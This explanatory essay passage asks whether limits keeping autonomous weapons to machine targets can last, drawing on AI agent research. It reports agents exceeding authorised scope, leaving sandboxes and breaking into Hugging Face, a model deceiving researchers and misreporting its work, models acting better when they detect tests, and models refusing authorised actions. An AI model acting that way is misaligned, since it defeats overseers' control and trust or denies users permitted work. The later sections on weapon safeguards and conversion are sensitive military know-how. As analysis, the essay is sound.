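Clearer instructions also helped keep agents within their tasks, but it is hard to say how much. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, Qu and colleagues compared two versions of each request that differed only in whether they stated what the user had agreed to. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never exceeded its scope with the statement, and did so 17.1 per cent of the time without it. Removing the statement raised the rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent. But when the researchers also varied the wording, the files and other details, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

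A person rechecked 50 of the runs and found that the automatic scoring had missed no overeager runs, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The real rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table.

*DelegationBench* (2026), a paper on when agents should ask before acting, summarises another benchmark with similar results. Agents acted outside their authorisation in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, and those that asked the user first did so less often. Agents overstepped more under ordinary pressure than when somebody had planted malicious instructions. The paper also cites models that blocked unauthorised actions well but often refused authorised ones that looked risky.

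Low rates of rule-breaking can also mean that a model isn't able to break the rule. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) addresses this with 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by leaving its authorised scope. Each task comes in two versions, one with the limit and one without. If a model succeeds without the limit and gives up with it, it has obeyed. If it fails both times, the result can't be used to judge obedience. The histories of older weapons such as the Harpy include no such comparison.

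In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond their assigned task and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Better and worse from one model to the next

Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox it has deliberately weakened and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did this in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and 39 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, released in June.

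The models became more obedient without becoming weaker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, states that Opus 5.5 matches or beats Mythos 5.1, an update to Mythos 5, on many tests. Within about three months, Anthropic had released a more capable model that left its sandbox about a twelfth as often.

But Opus 5.5 did worse at refusing malicious requests. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused such requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A developer can make a model better at keeping to its task while making it worse at refusing bad tasks.

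Anthropic builds the sandbox scenarios to tempt the model, so the figures from them do not predict ordinary use. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. It found that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at a goal of the model's own, which is the same fault as in the tidied folder. Agents produce so much work that even a tiny rate can mean many incidents.

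OpenAI's models got better at staying within their tasks and then got worse, all within a month. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, was better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its model, in October, but had dropped the plan by the end of September. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether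 it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. It also tried to deceive the company's researchers, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

Overstepping a task is worse when the agent also leaves it out of its report. A user who has stopped approving each step relies on that report, and has no reason to intervene if it doesn't mention the overstep.

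The cancellation supports both sides of the argument over whether limits will hold. The company found the problem in its own tests and cancelled a release, much as Pentagon leaders declined to field LOCAAS, the American munition that hunted for missile launchers. But its tests had shown the previous model improving, and a few weeks later a more advanced version did worse.

More capable models have therefore been more obedient in some cases and less obedient in others. Obedience seems to depend heavily on what developers train for and whether they hold back models that fail. But a more capable model can do more harm when it does fail. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered it the riskiest model it had made for this reason, even though destructive actions had fallen from 25 per cent to 0.8 per cent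 over two generations.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than the company's other recent models to write that it might be in a test, and warned that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that stays within its task only when it detects a test would score well and still exceed its task in real use.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings during its behavioural audits. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic didn't report how much this changed the results, or even in which direction.

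Another post on the forum, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by the researcher peralice (2026), gives rough figures from a task with a tempting, illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but stricter safeguards, took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent.

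The test took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Taking a shortcut is also not quite the same as acting outside an authorised scope. But a drop from 34 to 7 per cent is large enough to cast doubt on any score from a test that is obviously a test.

Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut less often than Fable 5.1 even without the added line. In Anthropic's sandbox, most of the fall had already happened with Opus 5.5. It scored almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although suspicion had shaped its choices less often in the audits. But both models may have recognised the sandbox as a test, so nobody knows how much of the fall from 39 per cent would also occur in real work.

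Some of the apparent improvement in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may also have come from the model recognising the tests. It mentioned being in an evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to the AI newsletter Transformer.

### From coding agents to weapons

Target recognition in weapons such as the Harpy and the Molniya has a much narrower function than a coding agent. An image recogniser takes in a picture and outputs labels. It has no aims beyond its target library and no tools to choose between, so it can't exceed its instructions to finish a job. It also can't be turned against soldiers by typing a sentence. Someone would have to train it on pictures of soldiers or load a library that already includes them, and locks on the weapon's software might prevent this.

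The results for coding agents are therefore almost no help in predicting how such a recogniser will behave. It can still break a machine-target limit by misidentifying a target, and its owners can change its target library.

A target library excludes soldiers by not containing them, but a general model has already learned about tanks, soldiers and petrol stations from its training data. An officer could give it a new kind of target within seconds with an instruction in ordinary language. Soldiers therefore have to be excluded through instructions, training or permissions, and each of these can fail in the ways coding agents have shown.

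Suppose a general model directs 20 drones and is ordered to destroy two radars and nothing else. The radars switch off and the drones can't find them. If the model behaved like an overeager coding agent, it might send a drone at a lorry carrying the radar crew, since that would also put the radars out of action. Nobody would have ordered the attack, and the model would have no hostile aim. Tests on files and passwords can't show how likely this is, but they are a reason to test for it before a general model controls any weapon.

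Testing a general model would be harder than testing a recogniser, because a general model might identify a test and behave better during it. A recogniser can't do that, though it may do worse in battle than on a test range because of smoke, bad weather or unfamiliar vehicles. Senior review in the United States relies partly on test results, so officials could approve a weapon that showed restraint partly because it was being tested.

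Stopping to ask reduced overreach in the coding studies, but it is also harder for a weapon to do. A coding agent can wait overnight for an answer, but a drone can't ask anyone if its link has failed.

Even perfect obedience would not keep a weapon to machine targets, because an obedient general model would attack infantry if a commander ordered it to. Staying within scope prevents attacks that nobody ordered, but not widening, reuse or repeal, in which people change the orders. The model could resist those changes only by refusing orders, and armies don't want weapons that do that. The Pentagon already objected to much milder restrictions when it dropped Claude.

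The findings about users may carry over to weapons more directly, because they concern people. A user who approves each action supervises Claude Code much as an operator uses a semi-autonomous weapon. If the user switches to automatic approval and watches the screen, Claude Code becomes more like an operator-supervised weapon. Bode describes air defence crews making a similar change over decades, while many Claude Code users made it within 750 sessions.

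Operators of weapons might be slower to make the change. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to check, and that people may hand over control more slowly where checking the work takes as much skill as doing it. A missile strike on the wrong aircraft also can't be undone. But a crew with 64 interceptors and a raid overhead would have a much stronger reason to switch to automatic than a programmer, who can approve every step without being under fire.

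## What could stop a weapon from being switched to other targets?

A crew under fire has good reasons to loosen the limits on its weapon, so a machine-target limit is more likely to last if loosening it takes time, tools or someone else's permission. Engineers can build such obstacles into the gun and its software, and governments can add reviews and records. Most of these obstacles help prevent reuse or misidentification but do much less to prevent widening or repeal, because a government that imposes a safeguard can usually remove it.

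### Hardware that works poorly against people

An army that wanted to use the Harpy against infantry would have to replace its seeker, which homes in on radar signals. Anti-drone weapons rarely have such specialized sensors. A radar that detected only spinning rotors would not pick up a person on foot, but this kind of radar works best at short range, so designers would probably want to add a camera. An infrared camera that can detect a drone's motor can also detect body heat.

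Designers could instead limit what the weapon fires. A net, or a light interceptor that rams its target in the air, would be much less useful against infantry than a machine gun. But a net has a short range, and a launcher holds a limited number of interceptors, so it could run out during a large raid.

A steel stop on the mounting could also limit a gun's targets by keeping its barrel at least 5 degrees above horizontal. On flat ground the gun could never aim at a standing soldier, though it could still hit one on a hillside or a roof. But it also could not aim at a drone flying at 50 metres until the drone was about 570 metres away. At 180 kilometres an hour, the drone would cover that distance in about 11 seconds.

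A workshop could probably remove the stop, but only one gun at a time, and anyone who looked at the mounting could see the change. Physical limits are therefore the only safeguard here that would slow even a government that had openly repealed its rule.

### A locked target library

A digital signature can stop a unit from editing its weapon's target library in the field. The office that approves the library uses a secret key to produce a code for that exact file, and the weapon checks the code before it loads the file. If a soldier or a hacker adds a target class, the check fails and the weapon keeps the old library.

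The lock can stop a local commander from switching the weapon to other targets, but it doesn't restrain whoever holds the key. A ministry with the key could widen the limit by signing a longer list of targets. The lock also doesn't prevent the weapon from misidentifying a target.

Requiring signed updates slows changes to a weapon, so when an enemy brings in a new model of drone, people may die while an office prepares and signs the update. The Department of Defense directive requires "anti-tamper mechanisms", but it also requires testers to confirm that a weapon's AI "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Rapid reprogramming can improve safety too, because engineers may need to correct a weapon that has started attacking the wrong things.

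An army could ease this tension by using two keys. A technical office near the front could use one to add new drone models within hours. Adding any new category of target, such as vehicles or people, would require a second key that only the testing office held.

Designers can also make a weapon harder to switch to human targets by leaving out software that recognises people. If a gun can already detect people, an engineer only has to change what it does when it detects one. But without that software, the gun can't hold its fire when a person is behind a drone, so accidents are more likely.

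### Limits on place, time and height

A Pentagon directive requires an autonomous weapon to stop or request input from an operator if it can't keep to the time and area its commander intended. Scharre takes this to mean the Pentagon cannot field a weapon without limits on time and area. But the directive sets no maximum for either, so a commander could intend a large area and a long time.

These bounds mainly reduce misidentification. A gun set not to fire into a runway's approach path can't shoot down a jet there, even if its software misidentifies the jet. A minimum height could also help prevent a gun from being switched to other targets, because a gun that fires only at objects more than 30 metres up won't fire at infantry on level ground.

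Unlike a steel stop, a height limit in software is easy to change, and crews would have an innocent reason to change it. If attacking aircraft began flying at 20 metres, the crew would lower the limit to 10, and the gun might then be able to hit soldiers on a nearby slope, even though nobody had decided to target people.

Moving weapons also need to know where they are, and jamming can block satellite navigation. A weapon that stops when it loses its position is safer, but the enemy can then stop it by jamming the signal.

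### The US rule on changed targets

The American directive requires a new senior review of a modified weapon if certain features "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon "so as to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". These features are the weapon's algorithms, its intended missions, operational environments and targets, and the countermeasures its designers expect from the enemy.

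The rule is meant to cover reuse, but it could also apply if someone quietly widened one weapon's target list. That depends on how broadly the first approval described the targets. If officials approved a drone to attack "armoured vehicles", adding a new model of tank would hardly count as a substantial difference. The directive doesn't define "substantially", and its working group waits to be asked before advising on whether a weapon needs review.

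This rule probably doesn't cover most anti-drone guns, because they never needed a first review. But a separate paragraph requires a review if the military modifies such a gun, unless the new use also fits an exemption. Adding infantry to the gun's targets would therefore require a review.

There is no public record of either provision being used, or even of a first senior review. Breaking Defense pointed out that any weapon that qualified could have received a waiver instead. When DefenseScoop (2023), a military technology news site, asked whether any weapon had been approved under the new text, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how strictly officials would handle a second review.

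The waiver has also become easier to request. Scharre notes that the 2012 text joined the requesting officials with "and", while the 2023 text uses "or", so in theory any one of them can now ask the deputy secretary alone. The weapon may also be used before Congress learns of the waiver. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive itself and explain its reasons. That is one of the few safeguards against widening, although the notice does not go to the public.

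### Engagement records

A log can show that a weapon took a bad shot, though it can't prevent one. A useful entry would include the sensor image, the label the software gave the target, the version of the target library, the weapon's mode and the name of the person supervising. An investigator could use the log to find aircraft that the software had mislabelled and to see when a gun's targets had changed.

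The 2023 directive requires the services to collect data from weapons after initial operational testing, as the Pentagon's testing office directs. They must also test later changes to check that they don't weaken critical safety features. The Senate's draft defence bill would add central incident records.

Logs are cheap to store. The greater drawback is that an enemy who captured them could learn what the weapon fails to recognise. Logs also offer little protection if they stay with a unit that has something to hide, so the weapon should automatically send a copy elsewhere. Jamming may delay this, but the weapon can send the copy when the link returns.

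### Checking another country's weapons

Even with all these safeguards, a rival government has to trust an army's claim that its weapons are limited to machine targets. Older arms control treaties could often rely on physical differences between banned and permitted weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because their warheads were arranged differently.

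Inspectors can count gun turrets or look for bomb racks under a drone's wings, but a target library has nothing physical to measure, and an army can change it after the inspectors leave. Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that armed forces would find any inspection of their control software far too intrusive.

The difficulty has already come up in Libya, where a 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had chosen their targets. Just Security reports that the manufacturer disputes this. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that a senior Turkish official also denied that the drones had chosen their targets, but acknowledged that Turkish weapons were capable of doing so. Five years after the UN report, outsiders still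 can't settle what software the drones were running.

CSET's *AI Verification* proposes limited software inspections to check whether any AI in a system could control a regulated function, such as firing. These inspections would suit a ban on all autonomous attacks. They would help less with a machine-target limit, which allows AI to fire at machines, because inspectors would have to find out what the AI will fire at.

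Altmann's own proposal, developed with the physicist Mark Gubrud, is to check attacks afterwards. It works in four steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands given and a video of the operator's hands. The weapon separately records when it fired. Both records stay with the country that owns them.
2. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each record. Changing a single bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
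3. An international organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link.
4. Months later, when the information no longer has military value, the organisation asks for the records of some attacks and recomputes the hashes. If they match, nobody has altered the records since.

Altmann designed this scheme to prove that a person was in control, so it would need changes to check target types. Each record could include the image of the target and a hash of the library in use, so that an inspector could confirm that the gun had fired at a drone. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the original record was honest, and a government could leave an attack out of the records. Altmann suggests comparing the records with witness accounts and says that ways of cheating still need systematic study.

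Captured weapons are a second source of evidence, and examining them doesn't require the owner's cooperation. Kallenborn recommends checking downed drones for flight logs, video and components. A drone that can't receive commands was probably autonomous, and one without a specialised AI chip probably wasn't. But military drones may destroy themselves or, unlike the Molniya, carry encrypted software, and guns that defend bases are rarely captured.

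Other proposals are at an earlier stage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* suggests that secure hardware might let states prove to each other that their drones require a human decision. A state could evade this check by putting an ordinary chip in some of its drones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* discusses having AI systems review secret code without revealing it, but both sides would need to be able to trust the reviewing system. The paper also considers whistleblowers likely to be a key part of verification. They may be especially useful here because a programmer who adds soldiers to a target library knows what has changed.

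Governments would also have to want inspections. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Even a right to inspect may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that no one has ever carried one out.

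### Example: an anti-drone turret

Imagine that a machine gun on a motorised mounting guards an American base. It has a radar and an infrared camera, and it fires at small drones by itself while an operator watches. It is exempt from senior review. Its target library is digitally signed, its software sets a minimum height, and it sends a copy of its log to a headquarters elsewhere.

The table lists what would have to change for the hypothetical turret to select and fire on infantry by itself. The times are assumptions, not measurements. The gun and ammunition could stay as they are.

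| What must change | Who could change it | Assumed time | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that recognises people | The manufacturer or a military software office | Days if it can adapt existing software, months if not | Testing of the new version |
| Signed target library | Whoever holds the signing key | Minutes once the software is ready | The library version in the log |
| Minimum height | The crew, or a workshop if there is also a steel stop | Minutes, or hours for the stop | The log, or a look at the mounting |
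| Position and camera angle | The crew | Hours | Photographs, though the move could have an innocent reason |
| Permission to target people | Senior officials, or the deputy secretary through a waiver | Days for a waiver, perhaps months for a review | Approval papers, or a notice to Congress |

Recognising a human shape is the easier part of the software work. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that fire by themselves. Distinguishing a soldier from a farmer or a wounded man is much harder, and nothing in the table would give the turret that ability. An army in a hurry might use the turret anyway and declare the ground in front of it closed to civilians.

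With every safeguard in place, getting permission would probably be the slowest step, unless the deputy secretary waived the review. If there were no signature, no outside copy of the log and no review, a unit that already had suitable software could convert the turret in an afternoon, and its own officers might be the only people who knew.

The crew could also attack people without changing the recognition software or the library. An operator could point the gun at a soldier and order it to fire. Because that attack would be semi-autonomous, it would not breach the machine-target limit. After several such attacks, a request to automate the next one might seem fairly minor, so a headquarters that wanted early warning would have to check the log for manual shots at people as well as automatic ones.

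An enemy would see only that the turret had killed soldiers. A very fast shot might suggest that no person had selected the target, but an operator could have marked the soldier some time before. Altmann's scheme might not help, because his proposed ban exempts automatic close-in defences such as the Phalanx, and he leaves it to further research how the checking system would treat them. Even if inspectors arrived a week later, the crew could already have reloaded the old library.
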